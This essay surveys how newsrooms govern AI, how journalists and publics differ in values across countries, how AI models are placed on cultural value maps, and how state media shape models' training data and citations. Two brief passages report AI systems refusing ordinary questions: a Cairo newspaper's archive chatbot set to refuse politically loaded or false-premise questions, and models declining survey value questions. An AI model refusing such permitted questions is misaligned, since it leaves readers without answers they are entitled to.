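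*Platformisation, Power, and AI Governance in the Newsroom* (Elsheikh and Jackson, 2026), a study of the Egyptian newspaper Al-Masry Al-Youm, suggests another reason newsrooms might adopt similar rules. It describes "defensive AI governance", in which the newsroom limits and supervises AI partly to protect itself from the platforms that supply it. An editor in Cairo could thus require human supervision to stay independent of an American company, while one in London requires it to avoid a libel case. They would agree on the rule for different reasons, which is the kind of agreement Rawls hoped for.

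Dodds calls the similarity "bad news", arguing that newsrooms should experiment with different approaches. But a small outlet without a lawyer may do well to copy the BBC, and it can change any rule that doesn't suit it. Copying is a problem mainly when nobody checks whether the rule fits. The Reuters Institute describes a Danish method in which publishers define their role in society before they make any decisions about technology.

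### Pressure from governments

Law may also put pressure on newsrooms. CNTI's *Journalism's New Frontier* (2025) reviews 188 AI strategies, laws and bills from January 2022 to June 2025, which together cover more than 99 countries. Transparency appears in 124, data protection in 107 and algorithmic bias in 92, but only 20 mention journalists, news or the media. Most governments therefore weren't telling newsrooms directly what to put in their AI policies, though general privacy rules still apply to newsrooms.

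Some of the exceptions show what direct government pressure on newsrooms would look like. A bill in New York would legally require publications to label AI content at the top of the page, whatever editors thought of it. Under China's rules on generative AI, existing laws on journalism still govern the press. Egypt's strategy calls on the media to share "positive news of AI", a request that is hard to reconcile with press independence.

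Freedom of expression was the rarest of the seven topics that CNTI tracked. It appears in 19 or 20 documents (the review gives both figures) and in none from the Middle East, North Africa or sub-Saharan Africa. Many constitutions already protect free speech, so its absence doesn't prove that those governments reject it. But an editor there who wants to resist a censor will find no help in the AI documents. The totals reflect CNTI's collection more than the world's laws, because the researchers picked American bills for variety and did not review EU members one by one.

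### Bias in bought-in tools

Newsroom policies are weakest on the systems that newsrooms buy. Only 14 of the 52 policies that Becker and colleagues read require any supervision of the algorithm, and only five mention dependence on technology companies. De-Lima-Santos and colleagues found that the guidelines do not explain how an outlet can apply its principles to a model it doesn't control, such as GPT, so the principles risk becoming "aspirational rather than operational".

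The CNTI review reaches the same conclusion. Policies focus on what AI tools produce, so they are poorly suited to dealing with subtle bias inside a tool, such as a translation system that assumes doctors are men and nurses are women. They rarely cover procurement, when an outlet chooses a supplier and agrees terms. Even an outlet that negotiates carefully may later lose the terms it agreed. One paper in the review examined the terms of service of 16 AI tools and found that most allowed the developer to change the terms without notice.

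Human review, the usual remedy, works better for invented facts than for loaded words. Suppose a British newsroom's translation tool turns *tauheen-e-risalat* into "blasphemy". An editor who reads only English will see a fluent, accurate-looking sentence and approve it. She would need an Urdu speaker, or a test of the tool before purchase, to notice that the translation involved a choice she hadn't made. A policy can meet every common requirement in the table of 52 and still allow one supplier's vocabulary into thousands of stories.

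Two months before the Paris Charter appeared, Simon (2023) hoped in *Uncovering Similarities in News Organisations’ AI Guidelines* that it would address gaps like these. The Charter's evaluation clause, which WAN-IFRA would not accept, was an attempt to do so.

### Texts and practice

Neither large comparison covers newsrooms with unwritten rules. De-Lima-Santos and colleagues used only published documents. Becker and colleagues also obtained 19 policies they had not found online, but some organisations refused to share theirs, often because they feared giving away their strategy or looking amateurish. Both samples therefore probably lean towards outlets that were confident in their policies, which may well be the ones that had followed the best-known examples.

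Written rules are also weak evidence of what journalists do. Claudia Báez, a Colombian media consultant in CNTI's working group, writes that journalists in Latin America often use personal AI accounts without oversight, even when their outlet has a formal policy. She reports that AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months at the Colombian newspaper El Espectador. Rules that keep changing can add to the problem. Dutch journalists in *On Controlled Change* (2025) describe their guidelines as "living documents", but research cited in *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) found that constant revision leaves journalists unsure what they may do.

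Rules may still matter. The CNTI review cites a study of 185,969 tweets by 549 news workers, which found that journalists generally obeyed their employers' social media policies even when these restricted what they could say. But tweets are public, whereas an editor may never learn that a reporter pasted a source's interview into a chatbot.

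## What journalists and the public say they want

Newsroom policies mostly record what managers decided, and few cover the subjects that divide readers. Surveys give better evidence of how much people's values differ. If people in Lahore, Copenhagen and Beijing want much the same from the news, the dispute over charters is mainly about who gets to write them. Otherwise, even a charter written fairly will disappoint some of them.

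### Journalists largely agree about facts

For the third wave of the Worlds of Journalism Study, an international group of academics asked 32,354 journalists in 75 countries the same questions, mostly between 2021 and 2025. According to Lauerer and Grünewald's *WJS3 Methodology*, people qualified if they earned at least half their income from journalism or spent at least half their working time on it. Only seven of the countries are in Africa, and the survey did not cover Kenya, Nigeria, Russia, Iran or Saudi Arabia.

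In *Perceptions of Journalistic Roles*, Hanitzsch, Hamada and colleagues report how these journalists rated the importance of 24 roles, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Countering disinformation had the highest average, 4.33, and Chinese journalists (4.50) rated it almost as highly as Danish ones (4.61). In *Journalistic Epistemologies*, Arroyave, Vos and colleagues found similar support, about 4.1 on average, for telling audiences when a source's claim is untrue. That question was optional for national teams, and there are no figures for China or Egypt, where contradicting an official can be dangerous.

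Journalists can agree on this duty and still disagree about which claims are false. A reporter in Beijing might call foreign coverage of the Uyghurs disinformation, while one in Copenhagen might say the same of Chinese denials. The Beijing Consensus's wording on false information has the same problem.

*Ethical Orientations and Practices*, by Skjerdal, Jordaan and colleagues, reports that on average 21% of journalists thought it at least occasionally justified to publish unverified information. The share was 59% in Denmark and 53% in Sweden, but 9% in Brazil and 6% in China. These figures give little support to the idea that accuracy is a Western value that charters spread to other countries. The Danish journalists may have had in mind breaking news that a reporter labels as unconfirmed, and some Chinese journalists may treat an official statement as verification.

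### They disagree about government and social harmony

Journalists differ much more over their relationship with the state and over whether they should promote development and peace.

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Counter disinformation | Scrutinise those in power | Support government policy | Support national development | Promote peace and tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 4.61 | 4.23 | 1.05 | 2.66 | 2.83 |
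| United States | 4.24 | 4.05 | 1.44 | 1.94 | 2.89 |
| South Africa | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.09 | 3.49 | 3.85 |
| Pakistan | 3.90 | 3.33 | 2.89 | 4.01 | 4.25 |
| Egypt | 4.67 | 3.91 | 3.37 | 4.37 | 4.40 |
| Thailand | 4.41 | 4.10 | 3.81 | 4.27 | 4.12 |
| Zambia | 3.49 | 4.31 | 3.82 | 4.40 | 4.49 |
| China | 4.50 | 2.93 | 4.40 | 4.41 | 3.83 |
| All countries | 4.33 | 3.90 | 2.44 | 3.52 | 3.88 |

The widest gap is over supporting government policy. But journalists in Zambia and Thailand value both scrutiny and support for policy, so journalists do not divide neatly into watchdogs and government supporters. A Zambian reporter may see no conflict between promoting a vaccination campaign and exposing an official who stole from it.

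Journalists' priorities also differ between democracies. South African journalists value scrutiny as much as American ones do, but care much more about national development and peace. More journalists in Johannesburg than in New York would probably accept an AI system that gave some weight to keeping the peace when ranking election-night reports.

Some of the gaps between countries depend on how people use the scale. Egyptian journalists rated scrutiny higher than German ones did (3.91 against 3.52), but they also rated most other roles higher. People in some cultures tend to agree with any statement in a survey. To correct for this, Hanitzsch and colleagues sorted some of the roles into four groups and subtracted each country's average across the four from its score for each group. After this correction, the group that includes scrutiny scores higher in Germany (1.01) than in Egypt (0.20).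 The gap over supporting the authorities remains, with Denmark at −1.38 and China at 0.76.

Support for the authorities is strongest in poorer countries and those with little press freedom. Culture alone is unlikely to explain this, because the ratings can change a lot in about ten years. On the corrected measure, China's score rose from 0.07 to 0.76 while Singapore's fell from −0.01 to −0.59, although the latest Singapore sample was small. Tanzania's rose even more, from −1.34 to −0.17. But the share of Tanzanian journalists who would use hidden recorders also rose, from 10% to 70%, so a change in sampling or translation may explain part of the rise in Tanzania's score.

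Skjerdal and colleagues also asked whether professional standards should decide what is ethical regardless of the situation. Agreement averaged 4.02 out of 5 and was higher in Indonesia (4.69) and China (4.47) than in Britain (3.59) and the United States (3.23). In twelve countries, eleven of them rich, journalists gave more support to allowing exceptions in extraordinary circumstances. Relativists therefore can't easily claim to speak for journalists in the Global South.

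Agreement with this question does not necessarily mean support for universal standards, because the question did not specify which standards. A Chinese journalist may have had the party's rules in mind. Thai journalists agreed strongly that standards should always decide ethical questions (4.67), but on average they also leaned towards leaving ethics to personal judgment (3.35), so some of them must have agreed with both.

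### What journalists want from AI

Most of these answers predate the surge in generative AI, as Tandoc, Nicoletti and Blanco-Herrero point out in the study's *Executive Summary*. *Journalism in the AI era* (Radcliffe, 2025) analysed a smaller survey that asked about AI directly, with answers from 221 journalists in more than 70 countries, mostly in the Global South. In late 2024, the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a media-development charity, collected the answers from people who had taken its training courses. Because respondents chose to answer a survey about AI, it probably overstates how many journalists use it.

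Of these journalists, 81.7% used AI in their work, but only 13% said their workplace had an official AI policy. In the Reuters Institute's British survey, taken at about the same time, 60% said their main outlet had some AI rules. The two questions differed, but the gap is large. 42.3% expected AI's effect on the future of journalism to be positive and 20.2% expected it to be negative, while the rest were neutral or unsure. But 53.4% were very or extremely concerned about AI's ethical implications.

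Radcliffe argues that many leading models are trained mainly on Western and English-language sources and so may work less well for everyone else. Transcription tools, for example, may handle local languages and dialects poorly. Some respondents had similar worries. An editor in Tanzania feared that biased training data would lead to unfair reporting, though a respondent in Liberia hoped that AI would help journalists find bias. These are individual comments, so they don't show how common either view is.

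Radcliffe told the Reuters Institute that many respondents were optimistic about regulation. Yet only 19.7% knew of any legal rules or guidelines on AI in their own country. Their optimism is easier to justify in a country with independent courts than in one where the regulator also censors the press, and where journalists may need protection that the regulator won't give them. In Venezuela, the news platform Connectas created AI-generated presenters, and Radcliffe suggested that journalists can use such presenters to report the news anonymously.

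### Defensive AI governance in Cairo

Elsheikh and Jackson studied one newsroom in more depth. In October 2025 they interviewed six journalists, editors and technical staff at the Egyptian newspaper Al-Masry Al-Youm and read its internal policy documents. The newspaper began using generative AI after joining a Google-backed training programme in 2024. Its journalists may use AI to find patterns in data, but editors are much stricter about tools that write text. One journalist described a notice threatening to deduct three days' pay for misuse.

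This "defensive AI governance", as Elsheikh and Jackson call it, puts protecting the organisation ahead of transforming its work. They give it four features:

- **Limitation:** staff use AI only for tasks that seem useful and low-risk.
- **Supervision:** a person checks what the system produces.
- **Containment by rules:** the organisation sets boundaries and punishes misuse.
- **Protection of infrastructure:** technical staff try to control who takes the paper's articles and data.

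The last feature is the least common in other newsrooms' policies. AI companies' programs copy thousands of the paper's articles, which raises its server costs without sending it readers. A technical manager said the paper could block a company after 200 articles and ask it to pay for more, but admitted Egyptian publishers had no common position and little bargaining power.

The staff complained about accuracy as well as money. Some of their data tools fail on Arabic text, so the data team translates it into English and back, which doubles the work. One journalist became convinced during the Gaza war that AI systems were biased, and said, "I would never ask ChatGPT about casualties or political facts in Gaza." The researchers did not test whether ChatGPT's answers were biased. But the journalist distrusted it because it may get the facts wrong, and that reason would make sense in any newsroom.

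The newspaper also built a chatbot that uses its archive to answer questions. Staff set it to refuse "politically loaded or false questions", such as one that assumes a former president is still in office. Correcting the mistake would help the reader more than refusing to answer. Refusing politically loaded questions could also protect the paper from the government, but researchers are unlikely to learn how often that is the motive from six interviews in a country that jails journalists.

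### Public comfort with AI-made news

People's comfort with AI-made news varies widely by country. ThePrint's *Indians biggest consumers of AI-generated news & most comfortable with it* reports figures from the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, in which 44% of respondents in India were comfortable with it, compared with 11% in Britain and 10% in Belgium and Finland. The Indian respondents were mainly English-speaking internet users, so the figure is weak evidence about Indians who read only Hindi. An Indian reader may also like AI news without sharing the system's values, for example because it translates well or because the local newspapers are worse.

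The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that trust in news was at its lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 17% of people aged 18 to 24 use chatbots for news, compared with 10% of all respondents. Despite falling trust, people still support principles such as impartiality, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. But views of public broadcasters depend heavily on political ideology in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States. A chatbot that adopted "British values" on the BBC would therefore have to favour one side of a political disagreement within Britain.

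### OpenAI asks the public

AI companies have also begun to ask people how models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and about a third of whom lived in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the rules in its Model Spec.

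People agreed with this model about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disputes were concentrated on sexual or graphic content and on two subjects that come up constantly in news: political content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less reassuring than it looks. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, guessing would produce 50%. OpenAI also concedes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its model interpreted the rules, which could raise agreement. The company looked for preferences its participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, so the average can't show whether Kenyans and Americans disagreed about political answers.

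OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others, and set some aside on principle or as impractical. Some proposals clarified what the rules were already meant to do, while others would have changed a principle. Reviewers considered risks that individual answers could not reveal, such as whether a looser rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. Such risks are a sensible reason to overrule a survey. But OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and made the final decision, and it didn't ask participants whether its proposals matched what they meant.

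### Differences between and within countries

Researchers are also collecting preferences that developers can use to train models. For one collection, Community Alignment, 3,500 people in five countries, including India and Brazil, chose between chatbot answers. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, objected that such choices don't isolate the values behind them, and that five countries are too few. They started from a face-to-face survey of nationally representative samples, covering 156,658 people in 92 countries. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries and kept the questions about how people ought to live. They then used language models to turn each person's answers into realistic requests, each with one reply the person would probably prefer and one they would not. The resulting dataset has about 500,000 examples, all in English.

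To check that national differences were real, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple program to guess from people's original survey answers whether they came from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. With the machine-written examples it was right 78% of the time, so the conversion lost some of the national differences but kept most.

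It would be easy to conclude that people in each country think alike. But a program can identify countries from many small differences. Suppose that on each of 41 unrelated questions, 60% of people in country A say yes and 40% in country B do. Guessing a person's country from whether most of their answers are yes would be right about 90% of the time. Yet on any one question, two people from the same country disagree with probability

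$$2\times 0.6\times 0.4=0.48$$

and two people from different countries disagree with probability

$$0.6\times 0.6+0.4\times 0.4=0.52$$

In this invented case, nationality is easy to guess but makes little difference to whether two people agree on a given question. Countries differ much more on some real questions. But being able to guess a person's country accurately does not justify giving everyone in that country the same answer.

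Agarwal and colleagues also trained separate versions of a small model on examples from single countries. They asked evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan whether the trained or the original model's answers were more typical of their country's values. Evaluators chose the trained model 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result in Brazil was not clearly better than chance. The test used the requests on which the two models differed most, so ordinary users would notice less difference. The trained models also kept only about 18% of the variation between countries, so they were much more like each other than the countries are.

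### What surveys cannot settle

Fear can distort journalists' survey answers. In more than half of the countries in the Worlds of Journalism Study, journalists reported censoring themselves. Tandoc and colleagues add that, apart from Ukraine, every country where a majority did so was in the Global South. Lauerer and Grünewald acknowledge that surveillance and violence prevented some research teams from following the planned procedure. In China, 71% of the journalists approached filled in a paper questionnaire, but this high rate doesn't show that they answered candidly. Some may sincerely support the government's policies, and others may have given the safe answer.

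Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They ask half the respondents how many of four harmless statements they agree with, and give the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "newspapers should be free to criticise the president". Nobody has to say which statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% probably agree with the sensitive one. The method needs a large sample, and it misses the views of people who are afraid to take part.

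Online surveys miss other people. Agarwal and colleagues could not find enough evaluators in Malaysia or Zimbabwe on the recruitment website they used, and OpenAI's language requirement would exclude a reader in Lahore who knows only Urdu. Low response rates are a problem in rich countries too. Only 4% of the Danish journalists invited to join the Worlds of Journalism Study took part, and those who care most about press freedom may have been the most likely to reply.

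Even a perfect survey would not show that a common preference is right. If someone in the original values survey thought that men have more right to jobs than women, or that bribery is acceptable, PLURAL contains examples defending that view. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave it to others to decide what a model should do with such views. A developer who trains a model on all the examples without deciding this is still making a moral choice.

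Journalists' preferences need the same scrutiny. In Sierra Leone, 47% of journalists in the study thought it was at least sometimes justified to accept money from sources. Low pay may explain this better than a belief that news should be for sale. A Sierra Leonean news chatbot should not present a story a politician paid for as independent reporting just because many journalists in the study thought taking money could be justified.

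## Tests of whose views AI models express

Researchers can also ask an AI model survey questions and compare its answers with those of real populations. If a chatbot's answers resemble Danish opinion more than Pakistani opinion, an editor in Lahore has a reason to check its summaries carefully. This was the first method tried, but a model's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Newer studies look for particular texts, especially state media, in a model's training data and then look for their influence on its answers.

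### Models on the cultural map

These tests usually use the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family, politics and trust since the 1980s. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 93,728 people in 64 countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten survey indicators that determine each country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. They include trust in other people, national pride, the importance of God, and whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified.

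One axis of the map runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put physical and economic security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and political participation. Johnson treats the map as showing how societies relate to each other, not as a ranking, and takes a shorter distance between two points to mean more similar values. To add a model to the map, researchers ask it the same questions. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) scores people's and models' answers by the same rule, so any gap between them comes from the answers, not the scoring.

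The first tests found that models' views leaned Western. In 2023 Atari and colleagues reported that models' answers to psychological questions most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A year later Tao and colleagues found that five of OpenAI's GPT models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. They attributed this to the training text.

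Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, including four from China and one Saudi-Chinese model for Arabic speakers. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including the four Chinese models, were in the self-expression half. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to its position on the map.

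Some of this tilt could be an artefact of hedging. In many countries most people say that homosexuality is rarely or never justifiable, so a model that chose the middle of the scale would look unusually tolerant. But hedging can't explain why four of the models consistently gave the most permissive answer, 10 out of 10.

The other two models refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion could be justified under all 30 versions of the instructions, and the Arabic model, AceGPT, refused the question on national pride. These are among the questions on which countries differ most. As developers train models to avoid taking sides on sensitive subjects, this kind of test will work on fewer models. Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, and AceGPT might have responded differently in Arabic.

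A model whose own answers lean Western may still hold information about other societies. In *The Culture Within* (2026), the distances between 43 countries in several models' internal numbers tracked the distances in the World Values Survey at least as well as geographic distances did. But models don't always use this information well. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models asked to portray different countries put nearly all of them close to the middle of each scale, far from the real survey results.

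### How to compute the distance

Most of these comparisons come down to a simple calculation. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, first convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest possible rating and dividing by the range. On a five-point scale, a 4 becomes (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.75. If *m*ᵢ is the model's answer to question *i* and *c*ᵢ is the country's average answer, the distance between them is

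$$d=\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-c_i)^2}$$

Suppose a model and people in two countries rate three statements from 0 (strongly agree) to 1 (strongly disagree). The statements are that religion should guide the law, that newspapers should be free to criticise the government, and that obedience is the most important thing a child can learn. All the figures are invented.

| | Religion | Free press | Obedience | Distance to A | Distance to B |
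|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, average | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | | |
| Country B, average | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | | |
| Model, "agree" listed first | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Model, "disagree" listed first | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

In the first test, the model's answers are closest to those of country A. When the researcher lists the same answer options in the opposite order, two of the model's answers move by one step and it becomes closest to country B, although the model itself hasn't changed. The calculation also averages each country's answers, so it can't show whether the model agrees with the majority in country A, a minority or nobody in particular.

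### Randomness or representation?

Khan and colleagues gave 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared their answers with those of people in 15 countries. They also reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its words. Neither change affects what a question means, but the models' average answers often moved by more than 0.114 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is the standard deviation between the countries.

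Khan and colleagues also re-examined another research team's claim that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. That team had made the model choose between countries. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. A news story saying that the model prefers Pakistani lives would therefore have reported a preference that appeared only when the model had no neutral option.

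Telling a model whom to represent did not solve the problem. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from a particular country would. Even with the better of two prompting methods, the models' answers were on average almost twice as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from each other. So one country's survey results were usually a better guide to another country's opinions than a model asked to answer as people there would.

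Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure how much of a model's position is noise. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between different wordings of the instructions, then divided the total by how much the models differed from each other on that question. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), meaning that the noise was larger than the differences researchers want to interpret. A friendly or combative tone in the instructions moved one model, Mistral-7B, by as much as 2.4 units on the map. That is about the distance between two different suppliers' models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, calculated from their published coordinates.

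Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *GYROval*. They gave twenty models pairs of defensible choices and varied the topic and the role the model played. For eleven of the models, they also varied the language and the randomness setting. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. If they are right, a newsroom can reasonably conclude that one model gives more secular answers than another, but not that either model's views match those of a particular country, such as Sweden.

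Even a stable questionnaire result may be a poor guide to how a model writes, which is what matters to an editor. Didenko and colleagues cite an earlier test in which models' questionnaire answers had almost no correlation (0.04) with what the same models wrote about concrete situations. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, also found that the values models express in questionnaires often differ from those they express in open-ended conversation.

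Questionnaires have a similar weakness with people. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals*, asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in a values questionnaire and then rank the values that mattered in realistic situations. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a person would put first only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared mainly about accuracy and the second about social harm and public order. They would agree on a charter clause about misinformation but might well disagree about a true report that causes a riot.

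Some researchers are building local tests instead of using a global survey. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 205 people online about Sri Lankan values, in Sinhala, Tamil or English. The researchers kept the 40 values that more than half of respondents endorsed and wrote 1,000 questions about which statements those values would justify. Newer and larger models still made many mistakes, especially in Sinhala. This tests local knowledge better than ten questions in English, but an answer counts as wrong if it disagrees with the majority of 205 volunteers. The final test is also only in Sinhala and English, so it doesn't measure how models treat people who write in Tamil.

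### Six studies of state media

None of these tests shows where a model's views come from. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced one possible source in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles based on government-written scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call this material "state-coordinated media".

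The first study looked for this material in CulturaX, an open training set made from an archive of web pages. The researchers compared documents by their five-word sequences, as Becker and colleagues did with newsroom policies, and counted a match when the similarity reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The share ranged from 3% to 24% for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, but stayed near the overall rate for pages about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would keep most of the scripted text, because other websites had copied it.

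AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised this text. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it closely reproduced the rest. Versions of GPT and Claude did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web pages. The official wording was probably in the models' training data, though this doesn't show that it changed the views they express.

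For the third study, the researchers trained a model themselves. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a freely available model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents: government-scripted articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers on similar subjects, or general Chinese web pages. All versions then received the same post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

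When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is "a democratic country". The version trained on the same number of general web pages still answered that China is an autocracy.

The fourth study tested commercial chatbots. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so the Chinese answers were not simply more favourable in general. When another AI model judged the answers, the figure for questions about China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0%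 for the larger GPT-4o. It also rose from Claude Sonnet to the larger Claude Opus, so greater size did not reduce the effect in these models.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern. The researchers also found that half of the political requests Chinese-speaking users made to ChatGPT were for text such as school essays and work documents. Official wording from a newspaper can therefore pass through a model into an essay that gives no source.

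The last study covered 37 other countries, chosen because each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The researchers asked about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in that language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the local-language answer was more favorable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the local-language answer was slightly more critical. The press freedom scores came from RSF, which has its own views about how the press should work, but other measures gave similar results. The study doesn't cover Egypt or Saudi Arabia because Arabic speakers are spread across too many countries to meet the 70% rule.

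These studies provide different kinds of evidence.

| Study | Kind of evidence | Repeated on newer models? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Matches in open training data | A count of documents | Involves no model |
| 2. Memorised phrases | Indirect sign that commercial models saw the text | Yes |
| 3. Extra training | Causal, for a small model | Yes, on Llama 3.1 |
| 4. Chinese and English questions | Causal for the effect of language, but not for the reason behind it | Yes |
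| 5. Real users' questions | As in study 4 | No |
| 6. Comparison of 37 countries | Correlational | Yes |

The third study is the only one in which the researchers changed the training text and saw the answers change. Its method only approximates how companies train their models. The researchers trained the model on the scripted articles last, and recent training material tends to have more influence than earlier material. Commercial models also go through much more post-training, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. The sixth study can't rule out other differences between free and unfree countries as the cause of its results. But the researchers also asked about the United States and China in each local language and did not find the same pattern, so it is unlikely that some languages produce more positive answers in general.

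Waight and colleagues repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on the newest models available at publication, and the results held. Companies could remove the visible difference between languages without removing the official text from the model, for instance by translating every question into English behind the scenes.

The effect is also smaller than that of direct control. Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model subject to Chinese regulation, and DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. Many readers would find that less surprising than an American chatbot giving answers more favourable to Beijing when they switch to Chinese.

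*Clash of Languages* (2026) tested models' political neutrality in 16 languages on 14 topics. The language of the question mattered, but its effect varied by topic. Two languages that differed on one topic could be close together, or swap positions, on another. An editor would therefore have to test a chatbot on the subjects the newsroom covers and in the languages it uses.

### State media as a source

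Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so state media can also reach readers as a cited source. Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared how often AI systems cite news outlets with how many visits those outlets get. They used real users' questions to AI search systems, about 40% of them not in English. When people asked in their own country's language and the system cited outlets from that country, it cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of visits. That figure is based on 2,961 citations in 16 countries.

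The state-controlled outlets did not get an unusually large share of citations for their size. A state-controlled outlet with 10% of a country's news visits would get about 10% of the citations, while a commercial outlet with the same share of visits would get only about 6%. The systems therefore seem to under-cite commercial news more than they over-cite state media. Paywalls and blocks on AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) are a plausible reason, though Carragher and Carley did not test this.

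The language of the question made a larger difference. State-controlled media received 16.7% of the citations when people asked in the local language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Most of that gap came from Russia and China. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Chinese produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media.

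A second dataset, of five AI systems' answers to English-language questions, showed no general preference for state media. This is compatible with the first result, which found the preference in local languages. But the evidence for local languages is weak. When Carragher and Carley gave each country equal weight, they had only ten countries and could not tell whether the systems favoured state outlets or avoided them. They say their findings on AI are best treated as hypotheses. Citing an outlet also does not mean endorsing it, since a good answer about the war in Ukraine may cite a Russian agency to show what Moscow claims.

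Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media articles in the text that developers use to train AI models. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a widely used collection of web pages. About half are repeats from different years. They include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC in state media, so they label each outlet as independent or controlled.

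In English, state media of both kinds make up less than 1% of the pages, but controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share jumped in 2016 because the collection included many more pages from controlled outlets, and again in 2024, mostly because independent outlets blocked the crawlers. When a public broadcaster blocks crawlers to protect its journalism, it also increases the share of training text that comes from government-controlled broadcasters.

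Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, which affects the size of the change. For example, the label for the American agency that runs Voice of America changed from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

State media supply a larger share of web pages in languages with little other text online: 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. In Uyghur, 58.5% of the state media pages come from controlled outlets, or about one in ten of all Uyghur pages in the collection. Not all state media pages are propaganda. In Norwegian Nynorsk, Māori and Scottish Gaelic, state media supply between 6% and 8% of pages, all from independent broadcasters, and a model trained without those pages would be worse at these languages.

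Li and colleagues' figure for Chinese is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, probably mainly because Li's team counted pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight's team also counted copies elsewhere. If 12% of Waight's matches came from known government and news sites, those sites account for about 0.2% of the Chinese text, close to Li's figure. The real influence of state media in other languages could therefore be several times what a count of official websites suggests.

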